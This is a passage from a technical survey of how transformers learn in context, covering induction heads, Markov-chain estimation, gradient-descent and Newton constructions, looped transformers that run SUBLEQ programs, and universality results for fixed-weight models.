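The example sequence is A B C A, with a start symbol ∗ in front so that the first A has a token before it to read. The table shows how the second layer predicts the token after the last A, with $\beta=5$, assuming for simplicity that the first layer has copied perfectly.

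| Token | Previous symbol, from layer 1 | Score with the last A | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∗ | ∗ | 0 | 0.007 |
| A | ∗ | 0 | 0.007 |
| B | A | 5 | 0.974 |
| C | B | 0 | 0.007 |
| A | C | 0 | 0.007 |

The third block of the last token now holds almost exactly $e_B$, so the model predicts B. None of the weights are specific to A or B, so the circuit works equally well for pairs that never occurred in training.

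In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) describe this circuit as three directions in weight space. One makes the first layer attend to the previous position, one matches the current symbol with the stored ones, and one reads out the result. They trained a two-layer attention-only model to recall pairs from its prompt. Their theory allows 28 directions for the model's weights, but learning concentrated on four. Three made up the induction head, and the fourth stored fixed associations, such as a surname that usually follows a particular first name.

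The model memorized the fixed associations first, which left fewer prompts for the induction head to improve and so slowed its growth. In a simplified model with fixed value matrices, if 10% of queries involve rare symbols and 10% of the others break the usual association, the gradient for the induction head after memorization is about 19% of what it would otherwise be.

### Counting what came next

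If a symbol has occurred several times, the second layer spreads its attention over all the symbols that followed it. In A B A C A B A, the symbols after the earlier As are B, C and B. With a large $\beta$, each gets a weight of 1/3, so the model predicts B with probability 2/3 and C with probability 1/3.

These frequencies are the natural estimate for a Markov chain, a random sequence in which the probabilities of the next symbol depend only on the current one. In a chain of order $k$, they depend on the last $k$ symbols. Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers on Markov Data*, drew new transition probabilities for every sequence, so a model could not memorize them and had to estimate them from the prompt. The estimate for order 1 is

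$$\hat P(b\mid a)=\frac{\text{number of times } b \text{ followed } a}{\text{number of times any symbol followed } a}.$$

They prove that two attention layers with one head each and vectors of length $3S+2$ can compute it. The error comes from tokens that don't match but still get some attention weight. Setting $\beta=2\ln T$ limits their total weight to at most $1/T$ in a sequence of $T$ tokens with at least one match.

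The best possible prediction adds 1 to every count first, because Rajaraman and colleagues drew the transition probabilities uniformly. In the example, with an alphabet of A, B and C, this changes the probabilities from 0, 2/3 and 1/3 to 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. The difference matters only when a symbol has occurred few times.

Counting is also a form of regression. Let the input be $e_a$ for the current symbol and the label be $e_b$ for the next one. The matrix $\sum_j e_{b_j}e_{a_j}^\top$ then contains the number of times each symbol $b$ followed each symbol $a$. A gradient step from zero multiplies these counts by a fixed learning rate. Least squares instead divides each count by the number of times its input occurred, because $\sum_j e_{a_j}e_{a_j}^\top$ is a diagonal matrix of those numbers, and this gives exactly $\hat P(b\mid a)$. A sharp softmax does the same division through its normalizing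 sum, so for separate symbols an induction head solves the least-squares problem in one step.

### Remembering more than one symbol

For a chain of order $k$, the second layer must find earlier places where the last $k$ symbols occurred in the same order. The simplest solution uses $k$ heads in the first layer, where the first head attends one position back, the second two, and so on. The score in the second layer counts how many of the $k$ symbols match, so it is highest where all of them do.

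One head per layer is enough if the network is deeper. The first layer combines each token with its predecessor, the second combines that pair with the pair before it, and each further layer doubles the window. After $\lceil\log_2(k+1)\rceil$ layers, every token contains its own symbol and the $k$ before it, and one more layer does the matching. The total is therefore one more than the $\lceil\log_2(k+1)\rceil$ layers that Rajaraman and colleagues give, since their formula would allow a single layer for $k=1$, leaving none for the matching.

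Surprisingly, they also found a construction whose depth doesn't depend on $k$. It uses feed-forward layers and layer normalization, and it packs the whole history into one weighted sum:

$$z=e_{\text{latest}}+2\,e_{\text{second latest}}+4\,e_{\text{third latest}}+\dots$$

Different histories give different sums because every whole number has only one binary representation. With two symbols, A and B, the history ABA becomes $(5,2)$ and AAA becomes $(7,0)$, where the first entry is for A and the second is for B.

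The dot product of these sums can be larger for a wrong history than for a matching one. The sum for ABA, $(5,2)$, has a dot product of 29 with itself but 35 with the sum for AAA, $(7,0)$, so a head meant to attend to ABA would attend more to AAA. Layer normalization can fix this by scaling every sum to length 1. A perfect match then scores 1 and AAA scores 0.93. Two layers compute these normalized sums, one for the history up to the current token and one for the history just before it, and the third layer compares them.

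*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) reduces the depth to two layers with one head each. The first layer computes only the history before each token, this time with weights $3, 9, 27, \dots$. For $k=3$, the oldest symbol contributes 27 and the other two at most 12 together, so a feed-forward layer can detect it with a threshold. Subtracting 27 for the oldest symbol and adding 1 for the current one gives the history including the current token, without a second head.

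| Construction for order $k$ | Attention layers | Heads in first layer | Layer normalization | Vector length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One head for each earlier symbol | 2 | $k$ | no | $(k+2)S+k+1$ |
| Doubling window | $\lceil\log_2(k+1)\rceil+1$ | 1 | no | up to $2k(S+1)+S$ |
| Weighted sums | 3 | 1 | yes | order $S$ |
| Weighted sum and threshold | 2 | 1 | yes | $6S+3$ |

The constructions in the last two rows use short vectors but require more precision. The weights of the symbols grow exponentially with $k$, so each parameter needs on the order of $k+\log T$ bits. This is plausible for a memory of eight symbols but much less so for one of a thousand.

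When Rajaraman and colleagues trained models for longer than earlier experiments had, a two-layer model with one head per layer learned chains up to order 4, and a three-layer model learned order 8, the highest they tried. The earlier experiments had suggested that two-layer models need more heads as $k$ grows. In a two-layer model trained on chains of order 3, *What One Cannot, Two Can* reports first-layer attention that increases over the three preceding positions and vanishes beyond them, as in the construction. This pattern supports the weighted sum, but it doesn't show whether the feed-forward layer applies the threshold.

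### What shallow networks cannot do

In a one-layer transformer, attention reads tokens that hold only their own symbols and positions. A head can't favor the tokens that followed an A, because no token contains its predecessor yet. A wide enough layer could still pass on much of the sequence for the feed-forward network to sort out. Rajaraman and colleagues bound the necessary size in their Theorem 6.1. Suppose that a one-layer transformer with $H$ heads, vectors of length $d$ and $p$ bits per number computes the frequencies for order 3 to within $1/(3T)$, on sequences of length $T$ over three symbols. Then

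$$2pH+dp+2\;\ge\;\frac T3 .$$

With 8 heads, 32-bit numbers and 100,000 tokens, the vectors must have at least 1,026 entries, and this minimum grows in proportion to $T$. The two-layer construction needs only 21 entries. The theorem holds even if the layer has a feed-forward network and layer normalization. However, it applies only to models whose accuracy increases with $T$, so it doesn't rule out a small one-layer model that makes a modest error on long sequences.

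Rajaraman and colleagues also prove lower bounds for deeper attention-only networks, assuming that attention in every layer but the last depends only on positions. A layer with $H$ heads can then multiply the number of earlier tokens that feed into a vector by at most $H+1$. With one head per layer, two layers can't match histories of length 4 or more, and three can't match histories of length 6 or more. These bounds don't apply to the trained models that reached orders 4 and 8, because those models had feed-forward layers and layer normalization.

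The assumption about positions is reasonable for order 1, where the first layer of a trained model attended to the previous token almost regardless of the symbols. At higher orders, the first layer's attention depended partly on the symbols. The bounds also apply only to networks that match histories in their last layer, and another way of computing the frequencies might need fewer layers.

### Sequences of vectors

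The elements of a sequence can also be vectors, as in measurements of a moving object. In a linear dynamical system, each vector is a fixed matrix times the previous one, plus noise:

$$x_{t+1}=Wx_t+\xi_{t+1}.$$

If every sequence has its own $W$, predicting the next vector is in-context regression in which each vector is the label for the one before it and the input for the one after it. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) shows that one linear-attention layer can take a gradient step on this problem if each token also contains the previous vector.

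Stacking such layers no longer gives ordinary gradient descent. In the construction for labelled pairs, every token attends to all the examples, so all the residuals belong to the same weights. In a model that predicts the next element, each token can attend only to earlier tokens, so the residual at token 5 comes from weights fitted to far fewer vectors than the weights used at token 50. When a later layer adds these residuals, the sum is not the gradient for any single set of weights.

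The solution is to leave the examples unchanged and transform the query. With

$$A_t=\sum_{i<t}x_ix_i^\top,\qquad C_t=\sum_{i<t}x_{i+1}x_i^\top,$$

the least-squares prediction is $C_tA_t^{-1}x_t$. The network approximates $z=A_t^{-1}x_t$ by starting from zero and repeating

$$z\leftarrow z+\alpha\,(x_t-A_tz).$$

This is the Richardson iteration, a standard way to solve linear equations. Linear attention can compute $A_tz$ with $z$ as the query vector and the earlier inputs as both keys and values. The inputs never change, so it doesn't matter that each token attends to a different part of the sequence. A final layer multiplies $z$ by $C_t$.

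For the one-dimensional sequence 4, 2, 1, the pairs are $(4,2)$ and $(2,1)$, which gives $A=20$ and $C=10$. The correct value is $z=1/20$, and the next element should be 0.5. With $\alpha=0.04$, the first three iterations give $z=0.04$, 0.048 and 0.0496, so the predictions are 0.4, 0.48 and 0.496.

Cole, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems with Transformers*, use this construction to prove an error bound. They assume that all eigenvalues of $W$ lie between two fixed numbers in the interval from 0 to 1, so that the sequence doesn't blow up. A linear transformer whose depth grows with $\log T$ then has a squared error of order $\log T/T$, even for the worst such $W$. Logarithmic depth is enough because each iteration reduces the remaining error by a constant factor. They measure the error against $Wx_T$ because no method can predict the noise.

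They also prove that a single layer can't do this, however long the sequence. The proof concerns a one-dimensional system $x_{t+1}=wx_t+\xi_{t+1}$ with noise variance $\sigma^2$. In a long sequence, the average of $x_t^2$ approaches $\sigma^2/(1-w^2)$, and the average of $x_{t+1}x_t$ approaches $w$ times that. A linear-attention layer can only combine these averages with fixed coefficients $a$ and $b$, so its prediction approaches

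$$\frac{\sigma^2}{1-w^2}\,(aw+b)\,x_T .$$

For this to equal $wx_T$, the line $aw+b$ would have to equal the cubic $w(1-w^2)/\sigma^2$ for every possible $w$, which is impossible. For example, if $\sigma=1$ and we choose $a$ and $b$ to give the right answer at $w=0.2$ and $w=0.5$, then at $w=0.8$ the layer multiplies $x_T$ by 1.55 instead of 0.8.

A single layer avoids this problem when the inputs are independent, because its fixed weights can contain their inverse covariance. In a dynamical system, the covariance depends on $W$, which the model has not yet learned. Cole and colleagues prove the bound only for a simplified layer without a feed-forward network, although they expect it to hold more generally. They do not settle whether a constant number of layers would be enough.

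### Training to predict the next element

In their 2023 paper on mesa-optimization, von Oswald and colleagues also studied what transformers learn through training. A mesa-optimizer is an optimization algorithm that a model acquires through training. Whether the term fits language models is a separate question. They trained transformers only to predict the next vector in sequences from dynamical systems, with a new random $W$ for each sequence. This is closer to how language models learn than training on labelled pairs.

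A single layer of linear attention learned almost exactly the weights for one gradient step when its input tokens already contained the previous vector. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) analyzes this one-layer case theoretically. It identifies a condition on the data under which training leads to the gradient step, and finds that when the condition fails, the trained layer generally does not perform plain gradient descent.

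Deeper models were harder to interpret. For a six-layer linear model, von Oswald and colleagues could replace the 3,200 parameters of each head with 16 and lose almost no accuracy, but they couldn't match the resulting formula to their construction. So they trained linear probes, which are simple regressions that predict a chosen quantity from a model's activations. The probes recovered both the next vector and the transformed query $A_t^{-1}x_t$, with a small ridge penalty in the inverse, more accurately in later layers. The model's error also closely followed that of their iterative algorithm with the same number of steps.

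Similar patterns appeared in standard transformers with softmax attention, feed-forward layers and ordinary one-vector tokens. The first layer attended only to the current token and the one before it, so the model had learned to form the pairs itself. When the vectors were large enough, a linear layer could replace any single later softmax layer with little loss. These results are consistent with a copying layer followed by a regression algorithm. But a successful probe shows only that the activations contain a quantity, not that the model uses it, and other algorithms could produce matching error curves.

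The experiments also distinguish least squares from induction heads, which make the same predictions on discrete symbols but not on vectors. An induction head for vectors finds earlier vectors similar to the current one and averages their successors. This works badly in high dimensions because a random sequence rarely comes close to an earlier vector again. Least squares can combine evidence from vectors that are unlike the current one. As the dimension grew, its error stayed nearly constant, provided the sequences lengthened in proportion, while the induction head's error increased.

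Finally, von Oswald and colleagues gave the trained models ordinary regression prompts of the form $x_1,y_1,x_2,y_2,\dots$ The models improved with more examples, although they had never trained on such prompts. They had learned to pair every token with the next one, so they also treated $y_1$ as an input with label $x_2$. A prompt with $n$ examples contains $n-1$ of these false pairs, which made the predictions worse. The error rose at first as examples were added, as it also does for least squares on the same overlapping pairs. Inserting a separator with a specially tuned embedding after each example improved the predictions considerably.

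A transformer can use a single layer that solves least squares exactly, instead of approximating the solution over many layers. The same paper introduced such a layer, called a "mesa-layer", which updates the required matrix inverse with the Sherman–Morrison formula. A two-layer model with one softmax layer for copying and one mesa-layer beat the seven-layer standard transformer on these sequences.

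*MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) replaced the sequential update with an iterative solver that trains efficiently on modern hardware, and scaled the design to language models with a billion parameters. These models predicted text better than other recurrent models, which compress the prompt into a memory of fixed size, but they remained worse than ordinary transformers at recalling specific information from the prompt. Softmax attention is better at recall because it keeps every token and can pick out a single match, whereas a mesa-layer relies on two matrices that summarize all the tokens so far.

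## Can one fixed transformer run any algorithm described in its prompt?

The constructions so far build one learning algorithm, or a few, into the weights. The weights can instead implement a general procedure for following instructions, so that the prompt determines the algorithm. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput and colleagues, 2023) constructs a transformer of this kind that works like a simple computer.

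### A computer in nine layers

The prompt contains a program, a memory and a scratchpad. Each program token holds one instruction, and each memory token holds one number. The scratchpad includes the program counter, which is the address of the next instruction. Each pass through the network carries out one instruction and rewrites the tokens, which become the input for the next pass.

The only instruction is SUBLEQ, short for "subtract and branch if less than or equal to zero". SUBLEQ(*a*, *b*, *c*) subtracts the number at address *a* from the number at address *b* and stores the result at *b*. If the result is zero or negative, the program jumps to instruction *c*; otherwise it goes on to the next instruction. With unlimited memory, this one instruction is enough to write any computer program.

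Suppose that *a* holds 3, *b* holds 5 and *z* holds 0. Instruction 1 is SUBLEQ(*a*, *b*, 3), instruction 2 is SUBLEQ(*z*, *z*, 1), and instruction 3 ends the program. The program keeps subtracting 3 from 5 until the result is no longer positive:

| Pass | Instruction | Result | Next instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | *b* = 5 − 3 = 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | *z* = 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 (jump) |
| 3 | 1 | *b* = 2 − 3 = −1 | 3 (jump) |

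Inside the first pass, the layers do the following:

1. An attention head finds the token that the program counter points to and copies its three addresses to the scratchpad.
2. Two heads fetch the numbers at *a* and *b*, which are 3 and 5.
3. Feed-forward networks subtract in binary. With four bits, 3 is 0011. Flipping the bits and adding 1 gives 1101, which stands for −3. Adding 0101, which is 5, and dropping the carry gives 0010, or 2.
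4. A head writes the result back to *b*.
5. A feed-forward network sets a flag $f$ to 1 if the result is zero or negative. Here $f=0$, so the counter moves to instruction 2.
6. The last layer removes small errors.

The heads find the right token by comparing position codes, as in the move instruction of Akyürek and colleagues. Here the code is the position in binary, written as a vector of $\log_2 n$ entries that are 1 or −1, where $n$ is the number of tokens. A code's dot product with itself is $\log_2 n$, and its dot product with any other code is at least 2 lower. In the construction, however, the scratchpad token matches its own pointer as well. The head therefore returns the average of the old content $v_{\text{old}}$ and the wanted content $v$, and a feed-forward network recovers the latter:

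$$v_{\text{old}}+2\left(\frac{v_{\text{old}}+v}{2}-v_{\text{old}}\right)=v .$$

The jump also needs only ReLU functions. If $p_{+}$ is the code of the next instruction and $p_c$ the code of instruction *c*, the new counter is

$$2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(p_{+}-f)+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(p_c-(1-f)\big)-1 ,$$

computed separately for each entry. When $f=0$, the second term vanishes and the result is $p_{+}$. When $f=1$, the first term vanishes and the result is $p_c$.

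The cycle takes nine layers with at most two heads each. Reading, writing and error correction use four layers, and arithmetic and branching use the other five. With $N$-bit numbers, each token has $8\log_2 n+3N+1$ entries, which is 129 for 1,024 tokens and 16-bit numbers. Doubling the number of tokens adds only eight entries to each token, but a transformer of any given width has a limited memory. Errors don't build up from pass to pass, because every correct entry is −1, 0 or 1 and the last layer can round to the nearest of these.

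Multiplying matrices with SUBLEQ would take a very long program, so Giannou and colleagues also built a version whose instructions can call functions such as matrix multiplication. It needs nine more layers than the deepest of these functions. Thirteen layers are enough to invert matrices approximately, or to train a neural network by stochastic gradient descent on examples in the prompt. The number of layers doesn't depend on the number of training steps, whereas Bai and colleagues needed $2L$ layers for $L$ steps on a two-layer network. The total computation still grows with the number of steps, because the looped transformer needs a new pass for every instruction it carries out.

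Language models add new tokens without rewriting earlier ones, and *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) uses this to replace the loop. The transformer writes every change to its memory as a new block of tokens, and it reads an address by finding the latest block with that address. Reading one number takes two attention layers, and identifying the current instruction and loading its operands takes four. The construction works with fixed numerical precision but assumes attention that puts all its weight on the last match.

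### Prompts that contain a network's weights

A prompt can also specify an algorithm by listing the weights of a network that computes it. Nakada, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering*, prove that a single seven-layer transformer can imitate any ReLU network of a given width this way. They write each weight matrix of this "virtual" network as a sum of simple products:

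$$W=\sum_{k=1}^{r}\tilde u_k u_k^\top .$$

The prompt has one token for each $u_k$ and one for each $\tilde u_k$. Given an input $z$, the transformer computes the dot products $u_k^\top z$, multiplies each by $\tilde u_k$ and adds the results to get $Wz$. It then generates a token containing the output of the first virtual layer, uses that token as the input to the second, and so on. A virtual network with five layers and 10 × 10 matrices needs at most 100 prompt tokens.

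The main drawback is that the construction needs very large numbers. To distinguish the layers, the position codes include a scale factor of at least $dTB^{4L}$, where $d$ is the width of the virtual network, $T$ the number of prompt tokens, $L$ the number of virtual layers and $B$ a bound on the length of the vectors. With $B=2$, this minimum is about a billion for the five-layer example and about $2\times10^{15}$ for ten layers.

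Nakada and colleagues then bound how well such prompts can approximate a function of $p$ variables that is $\beta$ times differentiable. Apart from logarithmic factors, the error falls as $T^{-2\beta/p}$. With two variables and $\beta=2$, doubling the prompt's length cuts the error by a factor of four. With ten variables and $\beta=1$, halving the error takes a prompt 32 times as long, and the theorem requires a virtual network more than ten million units wide.

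They also show that a prompt of fixed length can approximate any continuous function to any accuracy if one layer uses a special activation function that combines a sawtooth with a smooth curve. This works only because the prompt's entries can have unlimited precision. A $b$-bit prompt can specify at most $2^b$ functions, so if the entries have fixed precision, a prompt of fixed length can't approximate every continuous function to any accuracy.

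Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *In-Context Algorithm Emulation in Fixed-Weight Transformers* that two layers of softmax attention, with fixed weights and no feed-forward networks, can imitate any single softmax head, and so any algorithm that one such head can carry out. In the August 2025 version, every token contains the target head's key, query and value matrices, once unchanged and once multiplied by the token's position, so changing these entries changes the algorithm. For a head with 64-dimensional inputs and keys, this adds 24,576 entries to each token.

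The same version claims that a single attention layer can carry out linear regression, but the theorem guarantees only that for any set of examples, there is a layer that outputs approximately the least-squares weights. Taken literally, this lets the layer depend on the examples, so it could have the answer built in.

A sequel, *In-Context Universal Approximation, Compositional Generalization, and Algorithm Emulation*, extends the approach to a broad class of continuous functions of sequences. It also proves that the same transformer runs simple subprograms in combination when their prompts are joined. However, the weights are fixed only for a given class of functions, accuracy and maximum number of combined programs, as Chen (2026) points out in *DeepThink*.

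### Programs in the embedding

In *Fixed Universal Transformers*, Liu, Andoni and Hsu (2026) put the program in the embedding, the matrix that turns each input token into the first layer's input vector. Their fixed transformer can exactly reproduce any attention-only transformer with the same number of layers and heads, if the embedding is large enough.

When the target transformer has one layer and one head, the embedding replaces each token $h$ with the vectors $W_Qh$, $W_Kh$ and $PW_Vh$, side by side, where the matrices are the target's weights. The fixed transformer then needs only matrices of zeros and ones that select the right block for the query, key and value. If the target has a second layer with query matrix $W_Q'$, the embedding must also include $W_Q'PW_Vh$, so that averaging this block in the first layer produces the queries for the second.

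With $H$ heads in each of $L$ layers, there are $H^L$ sequences of heads through the network, and each needs its own block. A target with 12 layers and 8 heads, like the model of Garg and colleagues, would need an embedding dimension of at least 69 billion even without feed-forward networks. Liu and colleagues also prove that any fixed transformer that reproduces all the target's attention weights needs a dimension of at least $H^{L/2}$, or 262,144 here. A method that doesn't reproduce them might need less. With one head per layer, the dimension grows only in proportion to $L$.

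The fixed matrices can be random instead of designed. Random matrices of the same size work with probability 1, because the method fails only if they satisfy certain exact equations.

### From programs back to examples

An ordinary few-shot prompt contains examples but no program or list of weights. The transformer's own weights could write a program into spare tokens before the computation starts, but the weights would then determine the algorithm. Giannou and colleagues suggest that models such as GPT-3 might use similar subroutines, but they warn that their design "shares no similarities with how real-world language models are trained".

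Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Meet In-Context Learning*, prove a universality result for prompts that contain only examples. It covers classes of functions $f$ that satisfy

$$\int \lVert\omega\rVert\,|\hat f(\omega)|\,d\omega\le C ,$$

where $\hat f$ is the Fourier transform, which describes $f$ as a mixture of waves, and $C$ is the same for the whole class. The integral adds up the sizes of the waves, multiplied by their frequencies. It is 1 for $\sin x$, 10 for $\sin 10x$ and 1 again for $0.1\sin 10x$. Functions with jumps or sharp corners are excluded because their integrals are infinite.

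The transformer first computes a fixed list of $m$ features of each input, then uses the Lasso to find a weight for each feature from the examples in the prompt. Li and colleagues choose the features so that a weighted sum of them can approximate any function in the class. This resembles the feature construction of von Oswald and colleagues, but one list of features serves a much larger class of functions.

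The error depends on the number of features $m$, the number of examples $n$ and the depth $L$. Adding features improves the best available approximation. It also gives the Lasso more weights to estimate, but this costs little: in standard theory, the resulting squared error is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log m}{n}}$$

when the absolute values of the weights have a bounded sum. Four times as many examples halve this term, while going from a thousand features to a million increases it by only about 40%.

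Depth is a more serious limit. If each layer takes one proximal gradient step, as in the Lasso construction of Bai and colleagues, the error from stopping after $L$ steps is at most of order $m/L$ for $m$ features between −1 and 1. With 1,000 features, lowering this bound to 0.01 takes on the order of 100,000 layers. Faster methods could reduce this number. The theorem holds whether or not trained models use the Lasso.

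### Does universality weaken the explanation?

These results suggest an objection to explaining in-context learning by construction. If suitable weights or prompts exist for every algorithm, then their existence for gradient descent is no reason to think that a model uses gradient descent rather than another algorithm. The looped transformer can run gradient descent on the examples, but it can also sort the labels and return the median, or compute the best prediction and reverse its sign. The result about random matrices strengthens the objection, since even a network that nobody designed or trained can run any of these algorithms if its embedding is suitable and large enough.

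The objection is correct about existence alone. However, a construction also gives the number of layers, the width and the precision that an algorithm needs, and these differ greatly between algorithms. *Theoretical Foundations of Prompt Engineering* (2025) describes a similar change in approximation theory, from whether a network "can approximate" a function to "how efficiently and under what constraints". The universal constructions all have some cost that grows with the computation:

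| Construction | Fixed network | What grows |
|---|---|---|
| Giannou and colleagues | 9 layers for SUBLEQ | number of passes, with the instructions carried out |
| Nakada and colleagues | 7 layers | prompt length, with the size of the virtual network; scale factor, exponentially with its depth |
| Hu and colleagues | 2 attention layers | length of each token, with the size of the target head |
| Liu and colleagues | as many layers and heads as the target | embedding dimension, exponentially with depth if there are several heads |

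A real model has a fixed size, and most of these algorithms don't fit in it. Without a loop, a 12-layer network has room for only one SUBLEQ instruction, which subtracts one integer from another. Twelve layers of linear attention designed for regression can take twelve gradient steps, each using every example in the prompt. Gradient descent therefore needs only one layer per step in this design, which the universality theorems don't show.

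The number of layers required can also distinguish two learning algorithms. At a condition number of 100, reducing the error to a thousandth takes 688 plain gradient steps but only 17 Newton iterations, which Fu and colleagues' construction fits into 25 layers. A trained 25-layer model that reached the same accuracy on such prompts could not be taking one of these plain gradient steps per layer.

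This reply has limits, because most known results on the resources an algorithm needs, such as layers, are upper bounds. An algorithm that seems to need many layers may need fewer with a better construction, as when the number of layers for a Newton iteration fell from 13 to one. The known lower bounds, such as those for Markov chains, cover few tasks and often apply only to restricted architectures. Also, needing fewer resources makes an algorithm a more likely explanation only if training tends to find solutions that need few resources.

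Liu and colleagues found that training can miss solutions that a network can represent. They trained only the embedding and output matrix of their fixed transformers on a task that chains several induction-head lookups. With four lookups, the designed attention-only network reached 39.4% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing and 95.6% for a fully trained network. They attribute the gap to the difficulty of optimization. Adding residual connections and layer normalization raised the designed network's accuracy to 100%, although their universality theorem does not cover standard layer normalization.

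## What must be assumed for the constructions to work?

*Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) rederives the one-step gradient construction and lists the assumptions it requires, including linear attention, starting weights of zero, and tokens that pair each input with its label. Because practical transformers violate these assumptions, the paper rejects the construction as an explanation of how they learn in context.

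Without some assumptions, a construction only needs a few more heads, layers or digits. For example, if the tokens don't already pair inputs with labels, one extra layer can form the pairs. Marker entries, generous width and exact arithmetic are mostly assumptions of this kind too. When other assumptions fail, the same weights compute a different algorithm. This happens if attention uses softmax or only looks back, if the query acts as an example, or if the prompt's length differs from the one assumed.

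The table shows what the main constructions assume. The last row is a softmax counterpart of the one-step construction. He, Pan and colleagues (2025) found this counterpart in trained models (*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*).

| Construction | Attention | What keeps the query out of the sums | Must earlier tokens see later ones? | Where the number of examples $n$ enters | Vector length | Precision |
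|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step (von Oswald and colleagues) | linear | nothing needed if $w_0=0$ | no | factor $\eta/n$ in $P$ | $d+1$ | exact |
| Several preconditioned steps (Ahn and colleagues) | linear | mask | yes | division by $n$ in each layer | $d+1$ | exact |
| Gradient-step program (Akyürek and colleagues) | softmax | position codes | no | number of layers | order $d$ | approximate |
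| Gradient steps for general losses (Bai and colleagues) | ReLU | marker entries | yes | division by the number of tokens | several times $d$ | exact for squared error |
| Newton iteration (Fu and colleagues) | ReLU | sums run over examples only | yes | factor $-n/2$ in the query vectors | order $d$ | exact for each iteration |
| Least squares in one variable (Hagiwara) | linear | mask | yes | weights and readout | 4 | approximate |
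| Induction head (Rajaraman and colleagues) | softmax | not needed | no | sharpness $\beta$ | $3S+2$ | approximate |
| Two opposite softmax heads (He and colleagues) | softmax | mask | no | nowhere | $d+1$ | approximate |

### Softmax instead of linear attention

A softmax head can only average values, but two heads can subtract one average from another. Let $s_j=x_j^\top x$ be the score of example $j$ for a token with input $x$, and let $\bar s$ be the mean score over the $n$ examples. The first head uses the scores $\gamma s_j$, where $\gamma$ is a small positive number. Since $e^t\approx 1+t$ for small $t$, its attention weights are

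$$a_j^{+}=\frac{e^{\gamma s_j}}{\sum_l e^{\gamma s_l}}\approx\frac{1+\gamma s_j}{n(1+\gamma\bar s)}\approx\frac1n\big(1+\gamma(s_j-\bar s)\big).$$

The second head uses the scores $-\gamma s_j$, which gives weights $a_j^{-}\approx\frac1n(1-\gamma(s_j-\bar s))$. If the output matrices multiply the first head by $\frac1{2\gamma}$ and the second by $-\frac1{2\gamma}$, the constant parts cancel:

$$\frac1{2\gamma}\sum_{j=1}^n\left(a_j^{+}-a_j^{-}\right)v_j\approx\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n(s_j-\bar s)\,v_j .$$

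This is linear attention with the scores centred on their mean. The terms in $\gamma^2$ also cancel, so the approximation improves quickly as $\gamma$ shrinks. It isn't exact for any fixed $\gamma$, and a proof discussed later shows that softmax attention can't even square a number exactly.

Because $s_j-\bar s=(x_j-\bar x)^\top x$, where $\bar x$ is the mean input, centring the scores amounts to centring the inputs. With values $\eta y_j$, the two heads predict

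$$\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{j=1}^n y_j\,(x_j-\bar x)^\top x ,$$

which He and colleagues call debiased gradient descent.

On the earlier prompt with inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, labels $2$ and $-1$, and query $(1,1)$, both scores equal 1, so centring makes them zero and the two softmax heads predict 0 for any $\gamma$. Linear attention with $\eta=1$ predicts 0.5, and the correct answer is 1. For the query $(1,0)$, the scores are 1 and 0, so linear attention predicts 1 and its centred version predicts 0.75. The two softmax heads with $\gamma=0.13$ come within 0.002 of 0.75.

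Adding layers doesn't correct the prediction for the query $(1,1)$, which stays at 0. The centred inputs are $(0.5,-0.5)$ and $(-0.5,0.5)$, so each step changes the weights only along $(1,-1)$. In general, with many such layers, the weights approach the slopes of a regression with an intercept, but the prediction omits the intercept. With noise-free linear labels and at least $d+1$ examples in general position, these slopes are the correct $w$, so centring requires only one extra example.

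Centring removes the term $\bar s\,\bar v=(\bar x^\top x)\,\bar v$, where $\bar v$ is the mean of the values. Centring is therefore harmless if either the inputs or the values average to zero over the prompt. With standard Gaussian inputs, $\bar x$ typically has length $\sqrt{d/n}$, so the effect shrinks as examples are added. He and colleagues generalize this to show that $2H$ softmax heads can imitate any $H$ linear heads, apart from one such term for each linear head.

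A start token can prevent centring if it has the value zero and a large fixed score $B$ in both heads. The term $e^B$ then dominates the softmax denominator, so the denominator hardly changes with the other scores. For the query $(1,1)$ with $B=5$ and $\gamma=0.1$, the rescaled output is 0.488, close to the 0.5 of linear attention. The disadvantage is that softmax no longer divides by $n$, so the output weights must do so.

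With Gaussian data and an extremely long prompt, even one softmax head produces a linear prediction. Weighting Gaussian inputs with covariance $\Sigma$ by $e^{u^\top x}$ moves their mean by $\Sigma u$ without changing their covariance, so the average label moves by $w^\top\Sigma u$. Barnfield, Sen and Sur (2026), in *Multi-layer Cross-attention is Provably Optimal for Multi-modal In-context Learning*, use this kind of reduction to show that a single layer of linear or softmax attention can't reach the best prediction in their data model, where the input covariance varies between prompts, however long the prompt is.

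### Softmax heads after training

He et al. trained one softmax attention layer from random weights on prompts with 40 examples, five-dimensional Gaussian inputs and a noise variance of 0.1. With two heads, the part of $W_K^\top W_Q$ that compares inputs became approximately $0.13$ times the identity in one head and $-0.13$ times the identity in the other. The factors that multiply the labels were about $3.5$ and $-3.5$. As in the derivation, the two heads had small scores of opposite sign and large outputs of opposite sign.

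The learning rate fits too. The trained weights correspond to $\eta=2\times0.1267\times3.5006=0.887$, and the theory predicts that the best rate is

$$\eta=\frac{1}{1+(1+\sigma^2)d/n}=0.879 .$$

A single head learned a larger score factor (0.52) and acted as a kernel smoother with higher error. Models with more than two heads learned nearly the same predictor as those with two. In a four-head model, one head had positive scores, two shared the negative part, and one had weights close to zero.

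The prediction errors matched both ordinary and debiased gradient descent, which are almost indistinguishable at this ratio of examples to dimensions, so the evidence for centring comes from the weights. Replacing the exponential in softmax with $1+\tanh t$, $1+Ct$ or $(1+Ct)^2$ produced the same pattern of opposite heads, with effective learning rates between 0.88 and 1.01. The pattern apparently depends on the function being nearly linear around zero and on attention normalizing the result.

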